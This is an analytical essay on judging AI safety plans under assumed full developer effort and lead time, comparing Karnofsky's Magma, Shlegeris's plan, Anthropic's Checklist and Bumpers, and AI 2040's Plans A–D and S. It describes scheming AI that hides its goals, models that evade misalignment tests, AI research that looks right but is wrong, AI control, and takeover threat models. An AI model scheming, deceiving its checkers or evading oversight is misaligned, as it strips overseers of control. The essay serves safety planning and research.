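# Should an AI safety plan be judged as if the developer were fully trying and had lead time?

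## What is granted when a safety plan is judged at its best?

An AI safety plan is a company's or government's stated course of action for avoiding catastrophe from advanced AI. Catastrophe here mostly means misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over people. A reviewer can ask whether such a plan will work in the world as it is, or whether it would work if the people responsible tried fully and had time to spare, and the two answers can be very different.

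*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* condenses a plan for a company that is between one and twelve months ahead of its rivals. Two authors drafted the plan as a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments slow AI down. The company keeps improving its AI until the AI is capable enough, in principle, to do both AI research and the safety research it requires. The company then stops improving it and spends most of its lead using its AI systems for safety work. It stops this late because more capable AI speeds up safety research more. When those systems look trustworthy enough, the company makes a handoff, which means that people let AI systems manage further AI development and its risks. From then on AIs build their own successors, on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best people at practically every intellectual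 task.

The plan can fail because its method doesn't work. The company stops where it said it would and has months of lead time, but still ends up with AI that nobody should trust, perhaps because its AI systems produce research that looks right but is wrong, and the people checking it can't tell. The plan can also fail for lack of effort, if the company reaches the stopping point just before a product launch and decides that its AI hasn't quite reached it. Or it can fail for lack of time, if the work needs nine months and a rival catches up in three.

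In practice, the two authors expect companies to fall short on effort. They guess that companies will go past the stopping point too quickly and then, out of a misplaced wish to stay in the loop, put off deliberately handing control to AI systems. AI systems would gain control anyway as people became too slow to follow events. But a lack of effort can be hard to distinguish from a lack of time. A company that declines to use a two-month lead may be unwilling to slow down, or it may think two months is too short to help.

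Real plans can fail in all these ways at once. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends, and *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* treats the plan as lost if any one of them fails. One concerns effort: a future Google must spend enough of its computing power on alignment research (research on giving AI the goals its makers intend) when it could spend it on something more profitable. One concerns time: once stronger capabilities appear, there must be long enough to work out countermeasures. The other six concern the method, or facts about the technology on which the method rests:

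- AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps.
- Somebody can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
- Tests bring out dangerous capabilities where they exist.
- Google can align the AI that helps with alignment research, or can easily spot misalignment in it, or can do without aligning it.
- AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat.
- AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment at all.

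A reviewer who assumes that Google makes a full effort and has ample time therefore treats two of the plan's eight conditions as met. How generous this assumption is depends on how far the developer falls short of it. Suppose each condition had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all eight hold would be about 43 percent, and the chance that the remaining six hold would be about 53 percent, so the assumption would make little difference. If the condition about effort instead had a 10 percent chance, the chance for all eight would drop to about 5 percent, and the same assumption would multiply the plan's chances by about eleven. These numbers are invented, and the real conditions are unlikely to be independent.

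### What counts as a plan

Some plans are technical strategies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one on its alignment research blog. Researchers audit a model repeatedly during training, and if they see signs of misalignment, they find the rough cause, rewind the training and try again. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable.

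Other plans are company policies, for which *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* uses the company-neutral term "frontier safety policy". These policies typically commit a developer to certain safeguards if its AI reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Safety plans can also be government programmes, such as the joint American and Chinese delay of superintelligence in *AI 2040*.

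These documents differ in how much method they contain. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists one safeguard as users being unable to get a model to help with harmful tasks, even by trickery. This is a goal, and even a reviewer who assumes the best of OpenAI has nothing to assess until somebody proposes a way to reach it.

People disagree about how much of its method a safety plan must specify. An online critic asked Rohin Shah, whom 80,000 Hours introduced in an interview as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) Shah replied that he didn't think it made sense to "have a plan" in the way AI safety researchers commonly mean it. If he personally had one, he said, it might be to keep forecasting capabilities and risks some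 way ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat.

The critic thought that large projects need a roadmap, and offered ten-to-one odds that projects like the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project had one early on. The critic meant a set of core technical problems with plausible solutions to try, even if the researchers later discarded every one of them. Shah replied that Google DeepMind certainly had a plan by this standard, in a paper of more than a hundred pages. The critic doubted that the paper addressed superintelligence at all, and quoted a passage that left "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work. As Shah remembered it, the passage referred to risks other than misalignment. He thought the paper's defences against misalignment could scale to superintelligence, though he expected surprises.

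Shah's looser version is hard to judge once the reviewer grants full effort and time. If the method is to find the problems and solve them, a competent company with all the time it needs has very little left to prove, and the reviewer is then judging whether the problems have solutions. A list of problems and candidate solutions gives the reviewer something to test. The critic is also right that the test has to specify which AI systems the solutions are for.

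Shah has a good reply to that last point, which is that an approach must at some stage carry over from AIs that cannot take over to AIs that can. He thinks this gap is much smaller than the one between Gemini 3, a Google model, and superintelligence. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, he says his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. A plan that covers only the next stretch can be good for that stretch, but a reviewer's assumption that everyone will try hard does not make it a plan for superintelligence.

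### What "fully trying" can mean

Full effort means the developer is willing to sacrifice a lot for safety, is competent, and carries out the plan as written. A developer can meet some of these conditions but not others.

Developers can be more or less willing to make sacrifices for safety. The roadmap assumes a leading company that makes a substantial effort, but well short of a full one. The company would make very large sacrifices to prevent takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but it leans towards proceeding and would accept a large chance of takeover to improve its chances of winning.

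Competence has to mean doing well what people already know how to do. If it included knowledge that nobody has, the plan's success would simply be assumed. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it reported that its own capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, because the science of testing models was not always good enough to establish whether a model had crossed one. It also cited the research organisation RAND, which describes the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Both are gaps in method that remain however hard the company tries. Anthropic had set itself the goal of launching ambitious research projects on security, and by April 2026 it had launched them. Effort was enough to meet that goal, but it does not guarantee that the projects will produce the security needed.

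Judging a plan at its best also assumes that the developer will be candid about bad results, which is easy to overlook. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a model that crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that the company now argues this gave it an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. So a company might be sincerely ready to pause but never do so, because nobody inside concludes that a pause is due. Outsiders could not distinguish it from a company whose models are still safe.

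The best-case assumption also grants that the whole organisation acts on the plan, including those with the power to ignore it. In practice, a company's safety team may be fully trying when its chief executive is not. The roadmap covers a desperate case in which the leading laboratory may go on training more capable systems and its safety team can do nothing about it. It also covers the option of letting rivals overtake while the company puts everything into safety, which, according to the roadmap, chief executives would resist by default.

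Judging a plan "as written" also means reading its footnotes, which can contain exceptions. Anthropic's earlier policy had a clause under which the company might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Using that clause would have been consistent with the policy. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily take the policy for a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. If we assume a secure lead, the clause never applies, because no rival is close enough to trigger it. The newer version is similar, since Williams and Freund read it as committing Anthropic to stronger measures only if other companies adopt them or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Assuming the best case therefore makes both versions look stricter than they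 may prove in a close race.

### Lead time, and spending it

Lead time is how long an actor could stop advancing its AI before a less careful rival caught up. Spending the lead means using that time for safety work rather than for building more capable AI.

A company six months ahead of its rivals might pause for four months to do safety work, then hand off to AIs with two months of lead left. The roadmap recommends keeping some lead in reserve because the AIs that take charge must either keep building safe successors while outpacing less cautious rivals, or find a way to stall those rivals. An adequate lead covers both the safety work before the handoff and the difficult period after it.

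Months are only a rough measure of lead time. More research gets done in a month late in the process than in a month early on, because AI systems do more of the work. Theft also matters, because a rival that can copy the leader's models is never far behind. The two authors describe a case in which Chinese progress runs mostly on leaked American models and algorithms. American companies could then slow down early and lose almost none of their lead, since the rival would slow down with them. A lead can also grow while a company is using it, if the company's AI systems help governments verify an agreement or give them convincing evidence of the danger. A reviewer who grants adequate lead time sets aside the question of where that time comes from.

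### Two verdicts

Write S for success, meaning that the actor adopts the plan and avoids the catastrophe. Write B for the best-case assumption, which is full effort and adequate lead time together. Then

P(S) = P(B) · P(S|B) + P(not B) · P(S|not B)

where P(S|B) is the chance of success if the assumption holds, and P(S|not B) the chance if it does not.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the developer is fully trying and has lead time, and that the plan succeeds 90 percent of the time if so and 30 percent of the time if not. The overall chance of success is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.09 + 0.27 = 0.36. Three quarters of that comes from cases where the assumption is false. Raising the plan's success rate from 90 to 100 percent when the assumption is true would add one percentage point to the overall chance, while raising it from 30 to 40 percent when the assumption is false would add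 nine.

That 0.3 is an average over different situations. "Not B" includes a devoted company with no lead, a careless one with a long lead, and a careless one with no lead. Some of them may succeed because alignment turns out to be easy, or because half the plan was enough. A reviewer also can't get P(B) by multiplying the chance of full effort by the chance of an adequate lead, unless the two are independent. They probably aren't, since a company loses less by pausing when no competitor is close behind.

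The 0.9 is a conditional verdict, a judgement of how likely the plan is to work if a stated assumption holds. The 0.36 is an overall verdict, a judgement of how likely the plan is to work across all the conditions it may meet. One person can hold a hopeful conditional verdict and a bleak overall one, so quoting only one can misrepresent their position. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, and his overall view is that people will not solve it in time.

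Conditional verdicts can also be bleak, and they tell readers little unless the condition is known. The roadmap calls misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of its own plan, even though it assumes a responsible company is in the lead. But it assumes a lead of at most twelve months and leaders inclined to press on, which is a harsher condition than B.

The best-case assumption also differs from charity towards an argument, which means reading it in its strongest form. Charity helps a reviewer work out what the plan is. For instance, a charitable reader of Google's plan notices that the AI which helps with alignment research need not be aligned if people can reliably catch its misbehaviour. A reviewer who makes the best-case assumption supposes that the developer is fully trying to carry out the plan and has lead time to do so. A reviewer can read a plan charitably and still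 expect the company to carry it out badly.

A reviewer can judge a plan at its best and still use worst-case analysis, which supposes that things go as badly for the plan as they can, because the two can concern different parties. One of the lines of defence in Google's plan aims to limit the harm even if the model is misaligned, an approach that researchers call AI control. To test it, a reviewer can suppose that the makers have done everything they promised and that the AI works against them as cleverly as it can. Full effort and lead time are facts about the company and its rivals, so granting them doesn't require any assumption about how the AI will behave.

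## Which AI safety plans rest on this assumption, and what do they grant?

Few published plans assume both full effort from the developer and ample lead time. Most assume one and leave the other open, or assume a limited amount of each, and the claims made for a plan's results depend heavily on that choice.

### Magma

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, worked out what a fictional AI company called Magma, a name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, should do. He called the exercise a nearcast, a forecast that assumes key events happen soon, in a world much like today's. Here the key event is the development of transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Magma has good reason to think it can build such AI within a year, and it has between six months and two years before there is much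 chance that somebody else deploys it.

Magma faces two dangers. If it builds and deploys transformative AI, the AI may have unintended goals and take over. If Magma holds back, a less careful company may build the same thing and cause the same catastrophe. So Karnofsky wants Magma to build AI that is safe enough to help with the second danger. Magma trains its systems to be honest and to accept correction, tests them hard, and uses some to check others. It then uses them to patch security holes that a misaligned AI could exploit, to speed up alignment research, and to help companies and governments monitor one another.

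Karnofsky assumes that Magma has a lead, but not that it is fully trying. He counts the caution of Magma and its rivals among his most important uncertainties. He can easily imagine an incautious Magma that trains away each bad behaviour as it appears and spends little on security because it thinks its systems aren't dangerous yet. He thinks the prognosis for such a company is very bad. A careful Magma would keep testing and correcting its systems well after they had become useful products. Some of this work takes time however hard the company tries, since writing a secure operating system takes much longer than patching a particular flaw.

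His estimate is correspondingly wide, and he has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of AI takeover in this scenario below 10 percent or above 90 percent. He is hopeful partly because only a few companies lead the field, and he can imagine all of them investing heavily in safety and accepting long delays. He worries that one incautious company might be enough to undo this. His estimate assumes a lead but no other advantage, so it averages over careful and careless companies.

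Karnofsky's companion post, *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, examines what Magma could do if it were fully trying. It adds a hypothetical international agency that tracks transformative AI projects and acts against the dangerous ones. The post assumes that Magma and the agency are both "good actors", which mean to do what they can for humanity and actually do it, and that each sees the other this way. Karnofsky calls this setup relatively rosy, and uses it because it brings out more of the strategies that might be possible. The assumption is therefore useful for finding options, but gives no reason to expect that they will be available. He allows that the two might not trust each other, in which case Magma would have to rely more on steps that don't need the agency's help.

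Once there is trust, Magma can make deals with other AI companies, including mergers, so it is under less pressure to race. The agency encourages good safety practice and helps careful companies share what they know without giving it to careless ones. When some of Magma's AI is powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe, Magma and the agency deploy it to make everyone else's AI less dangerous. If that isn't enough, the agency can urge governments to suppress dangerous AI by any means necessary, including the threat of military force.

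Karnofsky assumes that Magma and the agency are good actors. Other developers may be reckless, which is the reason for the drastic measures. He considers whether Magma should release AI that might itself cause a catastrophe, on the grounds that a rival's AI would be more likely to cause one. He thinks this should be a true last resort, because any company, even one he assumes to be good, is likely to be biased towards thinking that the world is better off if it acts first.

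### A plan its author came to regret

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research reused Magma for a talk at a 2023 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. He thought of his job as making one period of a year or two go well. AI would not matter very much at the start of that period, and the economy might be doubling every month by the end.

In Shlegeris's plan, Magma has some slack. It can make less than full use of its AI without losing to competitors, and each precaution uses up some of that slack. It could use less intelligent models, which cost more to run for the same work. It could also require its models to give reasons people can follow, or keep them away from tasks where one bad action would be catastrophic, such as anything involving nuclear launch codes. In training, it would use AI to help people judge other AIs' work, and it would stage fake opportunities to seize power to see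 which models took them. Shlegeris thought people could plausibly be fine even if some of the deployed AIs wanted to kill them, so long as the AIs failed.

In choosing what to research, Shlegeris assumed that the company would be as smart as possible about alignment, and he told the audience that he didn't feel good about this assumption. He borrowed a distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, between failing with high and with low dignity. In a high-dignity failure, researchers develop excellent alignment techniques and the company implements all of them, but the AI still stages a coup. In a low-dignity failure, researchers don't try very hard and the company is reckless. Shlegeris found both plausible, and said it might be a terrible mistake to work only on what would help a company that was trying.

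In a note he later added before the transcript, he regretted sounding so relaxed. He thought there was something like a 10–20 percent chance of AI takeover if companies followed a plan like his and deployed transformative AI within ten years. It seemed totally unacceptable to him for a company to impose that risk on the world. The plan made sense only for developers already in exceptionally dire circumstances, and being in them would mean that society had already failed massively to coordinate.

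He explained this partly by saying that his estimates of the danger used to be much higher, so 10–20 percent had come to feel low. He also saw his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, and left it to others to keep them out of bad ones. Anyone who judges plans on the best-case assumption can make the same mistake. A good chance of success under the assumption can start to feel like good news, even though nobody has addressed the chance that the assumption is false.

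The 10–20 percent figure applies only if companies follow the plan. In the talk itself, Shlegeris had put his overall chance of doom at about 25 percent, though he said it fluctuated wildly from day to day. He thought it plausible to aim for an overall risk of about 1 percent, mainly by going slower. He would feel substantially safer if companies took a decade rather than a year to automate research and development. So in his view, a company that followed the plan would still be short of time. He still thought it worth getting developers to do at least this much, because he expected them to do something riskier.

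### Plans written inside a company

Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, was writing about a real company, so he had less freedom to choose his assumptions about the developer. *The Checklist* (2024) gives his best guess at the major goals that Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, must reach for the development of broadly superhuman AI to go well. He assumed that AI able to replace people in any job that can be done remotely would probably arrive this decade, in a business, policy and cultural setting not wildly different from today's. Under that assumption, the developer still has competitors and no guaranteed lead.

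The essay divides the company's work into three stages. In the first, the company prepares. In the second, it has AI at about the human level, and before the stage ends it must fully solve the core problems of alignment or, failing that, reach some goal that is nearly as hard and also rules out a catastrophic loss of control. In the third, the AI is broadly superhuman, and governments and other important organisations will probably be so involved that the company's own biggest decisions will have come earlier.

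Bowman asks a great deal of Anthropic, but less than full effort. For the second stage he wants security that can defeat all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. He describes the matching set of safeguards as roughly the most that Anthropic could put in place without heavily interfering with its research and products. He also worries that overly strict safety rules could force a clearly unwarranted pause, which would be very costly and damage the company's credibility. A reviewer who supposes that Anthropic would accept any sacrifice is therefore assuming more than Bowman did. Bowman also lists solving alignment by the end of the second stage as something that has to happen, and a reviewer can't work out how the company will do it by assuming more effort.

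Bowman's next plan, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), gives more detail on method. Its loop of audits and retraining rests on a two-part hypothesis: that the warning signs will fairly probably stop after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that a model that reaches this point is very likely to be aligned. Bowman wasn't certain of either part, but he claimed that, even without further breakthroughs, the work could almost entirely remove the risk of unwittingly giving misaligned AI at about human-expert level the means to do severe harm.

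The effort he has in mind is ambitious but feasible. The company would need half a dozen or so largely independent ways of detecting misalignment, each built to the standard of a serious product. It would also keep trying to defeat these methods with deliberately misaligned models.

*Putting up Bumpers* starts by assuming that developers may not have much lead time. Bowman would prefer a thorough understanding of alignment, but he thinks this could easily take many years. He thinks developers can't count on having that long, because they face competition and little regulation, and powerful AI has large benefits that people will want soon. So he recommends trial and error as the best option for a developer in a hurry. Later, though, he considers the possibility that alignment is enormously slow and expensive, with each failed attempt forcing the company to throw away much of a costly training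 run. In that case, the plan works only if competitors and regulators leave developers as much time as they need.

How much lead the plan needs therefore depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows when the company starts. A company that succeeds in three rounds may hardly need a lead, while one that needs fifty may need a long one and also has to worry that so many rounds have selected for a model that evades the tests. Anthropic even lets the competition influence how it interprets an ambiguous warning sign. Investigating more risks, and more deeply, is prudent when a company is reasonably assured that others aren't already taking much greater ones.

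Josh Clymer's plan of the same year assumes full effort, because he wrote it for a developer whose sole objective is to reduce extreme risk. A reviewer doesn't have to ask whether the developer would give up revenue, or even its own survival as a company, if safety required it. But since the developer's good motives don't slow down its rivals, the reviewer still has to ask whether it would have enough lead time.

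### AI 2040 and its five courses

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt sorted plans by how much political will they require. He put the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75 percent under Plan E, in which hardly anybody makes a dedicated effort. He thought people should concentrate on Plans C and D, in the middle of the range, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

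Greenblatt then co-wrote AI 2040 with five others, and the AI Futures Project published it in July 2026. Its lettered plans are similar to his but not identical. The main scenario describes Plan A year by year, more than a dozen supplements explain how to carry it out, and shorter sketches cover the alternatives. Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, reports that the team calls its method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by describing in detail how it might work in practice. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". It recommends the plan as plausible enough to aim for, but doesn't predict that anybody will follow it.

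#### Plan A: a slowdown agreed with China

Plan A assumes that the US government sees the danger coming and makes only good choices. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes America as wise "by narrative fiat". All other countries have to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they have reason to. The post's author wrote a small part of the scenario but speaks only for himself.

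In the late 2020s the American president proposes to China that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China agrees, partly because it has similar worries about the speed of events and the risk to humanity's survival. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would leave it better off.

Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to be worth having even if each expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories can make them. They then trace the existing chips, most of which sit in data centres too large to hide, and follow customer records to find the rest. Finally, they move all the chips to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. Equipment to monitor what the chips are doing would take a year or two to prepare.

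AI 2040 estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips, and it plans as if China had hidden the other 1.5 percent and were using them to train the most dangerous military AI it could. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. This gives the countries most of the time that Plan A needs. Karnofsky assumed Magma's lead, whereas AI 2040 tries to show where the time would come from. A reviewer can dispute the 1.5 percent or the decade on the plan's own terms.

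They don't expect the agreement to last forever, either. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades before they lapsed, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once somebody can train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, inspectors won't be able to find every project. So the governments should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

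In the early 2030s they together raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the greatest human geniuses and set huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. Around 2040, when people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, the AIs are given the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while human governments keep control of day-to-day policy. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon afterwards; it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, this last step is fast mainly for the sake of the story, and the AIs could take until 2100 if they needed to.

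Plan A assumes that the US government is wise and determined, but it doesn't rely on the good faith of China or the AI companies. It gives China a reason to sign and uses inspectors to check that it complies. Each company works in monitored data centres, where AIs from other companies and other countries watch what its AIs do.

If China can check on America as well as America can check on China, the agreement doesn't depend on American honesty. It does depend on America being wise enough to propose the agreement, pay for it, and keep wanting it through more than one change of president. The scenario gives some explanation for this lasting support instead of simply assuming it. AI forecasters become reliable enough that voters and politicians come to trust their advice, which helps maintain the political will. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the scenario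 also depended on an earlier change, with political leaders coming to see AI much as the AI safety community does by 2028, perhaps because events had forced them to.

#### Plans S and B: more will, or less agreement

Plan S, a full shutdown of advanced AI development, requires governments to give up far more than Plan A, which lets companies keep selling AI and promises enormous economic growth. In a reply to a reader, a member of the AI Futures Project team called Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. A contributor from Lightcone, which helped produce AI 2040, leans towards a version of Plan S meant to gain more than 25 years, but would also accept a variant of Plan A that lets algorithms improve while severely restricting the supply of chips. That variant might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

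A shutdown makes cheating more rewarding. A secret project with 100,000 chips would give a country little strategic advantage under Plan A, where others have powerful AI too, but it might give a large advantage decades into Plan S, when everyone else had stopped. Plan S therefore requires more of governments at the start and gives them more reason to defect later.

In Plan B, the lead comes from the US government's willingness to sabotage the leader's rivals. There is no agreement with China, but the government takes AI takeover seriously enough to attack, or at least damage, Chinese AI projects. Plans B and S are much less detailed than Plan A, and one author says he let the shorter sketches end ambiguously, so neither comes with a definite claim that it works.

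#### Plan C: the leader spends its own lead

The roadmap's Plan C is for a responsible company that has a lead of 1 to 12 months and makes a substantial but not full effort. It involves neither a treaty nor sabotage. The plan would also suit a US government willing to regulate its companies as strictly as it could without losing to China.

The first phase, preparation, has already begun and lasts until AI speeds up the labour that goes into AI research about threefold. According to the plan, AI before that point is too weak to threaten humanity's survival directly or to transform safety research. After that point, AI could do both. It might be scheming, which means hiding its real goals until it has a chance to act on them, and it would be capable enough for this to cause serious trouble. But it would also be very useful, so the company gets as much safety work out of it as it can while continuing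 to make it more capable.

The company next pauses for safety work, then makes the handoff. With an unusually large lead, it could also pause earlier and still have enough time at the main stopping point, but the authors think such a lead is unlikely under Plan C. If the company needed some further capability to help bring about Plan B, it might have to go beyond the stopping point before the handoff.

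After the handoff, the AIs have to deal with the company's rivals. If they find a way to align AI that takes few resources, they can give it away and expect competitors to use it. If alignment still takes many, competitors who are racing hard will refuse it, and the AIs would then have to outpace those competitors, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. By this point the company has used up most of its lead, and it is relying on its AIs to solve the problem that a longer lead would have solved.

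The authors warn that takeover is arguably the most likely outcome, which reflects how few resources they assume. Whole brain emulation, one of the alternatives they discuss, illustrates how limited those resources are. It would copy human minds into software, so that people could work at the speed of AI and would not have to trust its judgement. With very low confidence, the authors guess that this would take three to five years, starting from fairly powerful AI and with vast spending. They consider it very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

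#### Plan D: racing

Plan D is the roadmap's desperate case, in which the leading company races and its safety team can't stop it. Even the roadmap's advice to the team changes in this case. Because the team can't expect a pause, it may have to wait until the company's AI is more capable to finish the basic research that a handoff requires, and accept the danger of reaching that point. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present race conditions, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

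The table compares the plans for which both the effort and the time can be stated. "Time" means the lead over a less careful rival, except in Plans A and S, where it means how long the governments hold AI back.

| Plan | Who acts, and how | Effort granted | Time granted | What the author claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's nearcast, 2022 | Magma builds AI safe enough to help against careless rivals | Left open in the main post; the companion post assumes good actors | 6 months to 2 years | The odds of takeover are neither below 10 nor above 90 percent |
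| Shlegeris's talk, 2023 | Magma spends its surplus on precautions | The company is as smart as possible about alignment | Some slack, in a critical period of one or two years | 10–20 percent chance of takeover; fit only for dire circumstances |
| *The Checklist*, 2024 | Anthropic, or a similar developer, works through a list of goals | Large, but not enough to disrupt research and products heavily | No guaranteed lead; conditions much like today's | Things go well if the developer reaches the goals |
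| *Putting up Bumpers*, 2025 | Anthropic, or another developer, tests, corrects and retrains | Ambitious but feasible | Little at first; as much as necessary if alignment proves slow | Probably works for AI at about human-expert level |
| AI 2040, Plan A | The US and China slow AI down together | Full for the US government; China needs incentives and inspection | About a decade | The least bad plan its authors know of |
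| AI 2040, Plan B | The leader sabotages its rivals | A US government willing to sabotage China | Whatever sabotage gains | No definite outcome |
| AI 2040, Plan C | A responsible company prepares, pauses and hands off | Substantial, with a bias towards proceeding | 1 to 12 months | Takeover is arguably the most likely outcome |
| AI 2040, Plan D | A safety team does what it can while its company races | The team's alone | None that the team can spend | Loss of control is more likely than not, in Kokotajlo's view of racing |
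| AI 2040, Plan S | Governments shut advanced AI development down | More than in Plan A | More than 25 years, in one contributor's version | Possibly better than Plan A |

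## What speaks for granting full effort and lead time?

### Finding out which part is broken

Suppose a careless company with a three-week lead adopts an alignment method and then loses control of its AI. The method may have been worthless, or the company may have skipped half of it. A reviewer can find out which by holding effort and time fixed, as in an experiment, and assuming that the company carries out every step competently and has time for all of them. If the plan would still fail, the method needs more research. If it would work, the urgent job is to get companies to use the method and to find them the time.

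Granting full effort and lead time suits the division of labour that Shlegeris described, in which technical researchers help developers make the best of their situation and other people try to improve it. An alignment researcher can work on the objection that an AI could fake its way through a test, but can't do much about the objection that chief executives are reckless.

The AI Futures Project found a fault of this kind in its own plan while drafting AI 2040, as its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recounts. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had built an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Then they noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the scenario, and changed their view of which policies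 matter now. If they had stopped at the objection that Washington and Beijing would never agree, they would have had no reason to look for the missing technology.

Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) points out that the AI 2040 project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Friedman counts this against the plan, which has the whole system running in about three years. But a government that wanted an agreement relying on such inspection and monitoring would also need to know how far behind this work is.

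Diagnosis is less useful for choosing which methods to research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one method works 90 percent of the time for a company with full effort and ample time, but only 5 percent of the time otherwise, because it makes AI very expensive to run. A cheaper method works 70 percent of the time in the good case and 40 percent otherwise. If the good case has a 10 percent chance, the expensive method works 13.5 percent of the time overall and the cheaper one 43 percent, but a reviewer who looks only at the good case will prefer the expensive one. Shlegeris had this sort of mistake in mind when he worried about working only on what would help a company that was trying.

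### A ceiling on the plan's chances

If a plan fails even when the developer is fully trying and has time to spare, it should fail in worse conditions too. A reviewer who reaches that verdict can reject the plan without estimating how hard real companies will try, which is difficult to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who comes close to this verdict in doubting that Plan A would work as written.

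The argument needs a premise, which is that more effort and more time never make a plan less likely to work. Given that premise, P(S|not B) can't be higher than P(S|B), and the formula for the overall chance of success then yields

P(B) · P(S|B) ≤ P(S) ≤ P(S|B)

Assuming full effort and lead time can show that a plan is unlikely to work in practice, but not that it is likely to. If a plan has a 20 percent chance of working under this best-case assumption, its overall chance is at most 20 percent. If it has a 90 percent chance under the assumption, and the assumption has a 10 percent chance of being true, its overall chance could be anything from 9 to 90 percent.

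Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A, and that the plan's authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A or something like it is adopted. On those numbers, Plan A contributes about 4 to 17 percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The rest of that chance would have to come from the other courses, about which Kokotajlo is much more pessimistic.

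The AI Futures Project holds policy proposals to a similar standard. It considers it "a big red flag" if the people proposing a policy can't write a scenario in which it solves the hard problems. If they can, the policy may still be bad. The project compares the scenario to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid. A client can reasonably refuse to consider a firm without one, but shouldn't award the contract just because a firm has one.

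The premise has exceptions, though, and one concerns Plan A itself. The world would keep making chips during a slowdown. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought calls the accumulated computing power "dry tinder", because it would make the race faster if the agreement broke down. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that, as a guess, ten times the computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times would make it about ten times as fast. He thinks the supply could grow tenfold or even a hundredfold in a couple of years under the agreement. According to Friedman, Plan A itself puts the odds of the agreement falling apart or badly weakening within a decade at 48 percent.

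They propose making the new data centres easy to destroy. Both governments would hold switches that could disable them. America would build its centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. If the agreement failed, both countries would lose the new chips and return to roughly where they had started. Friedman replies that exposed data centres may tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy them because of a false alarm.

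The accumulated chips are a danger only if the slowdown ends early. If the agreement lasts until the alignment work is done, nobody uses them to race. So Plan A might do better than a race if it runs its full course, and worse than a race if it collapses after three years. That refutes the premise as stated, but the ceiling requires only the weaker premise that no other condition is better for the plan than the best case. A reviewer still can't conclude that carrying out half the plan is better than not starting.

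A visible lead can also provoke rivals. The AI Futures Project quotes the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who imagines a country that builds AGI and shows it off. Xi Jinping then realises he has badly miscalculated and declares a national emergency, and China races to build its own AGI, which it gets about a year later. A reviewer can allow for this by counting only the lead that remains after rivals react. But a rival can attack instead of catching up. Kokotajlo ranks World War III third among the problems that superintelligence raises, partly because China and Russia might fear that the leader would use it to overthrow their governments. A longer lead might make them more afraid, so assuming a long lead as the best case may produce a worse outcome than assuming a shorter one, unless the reviewer also assumes that nobody attacks.

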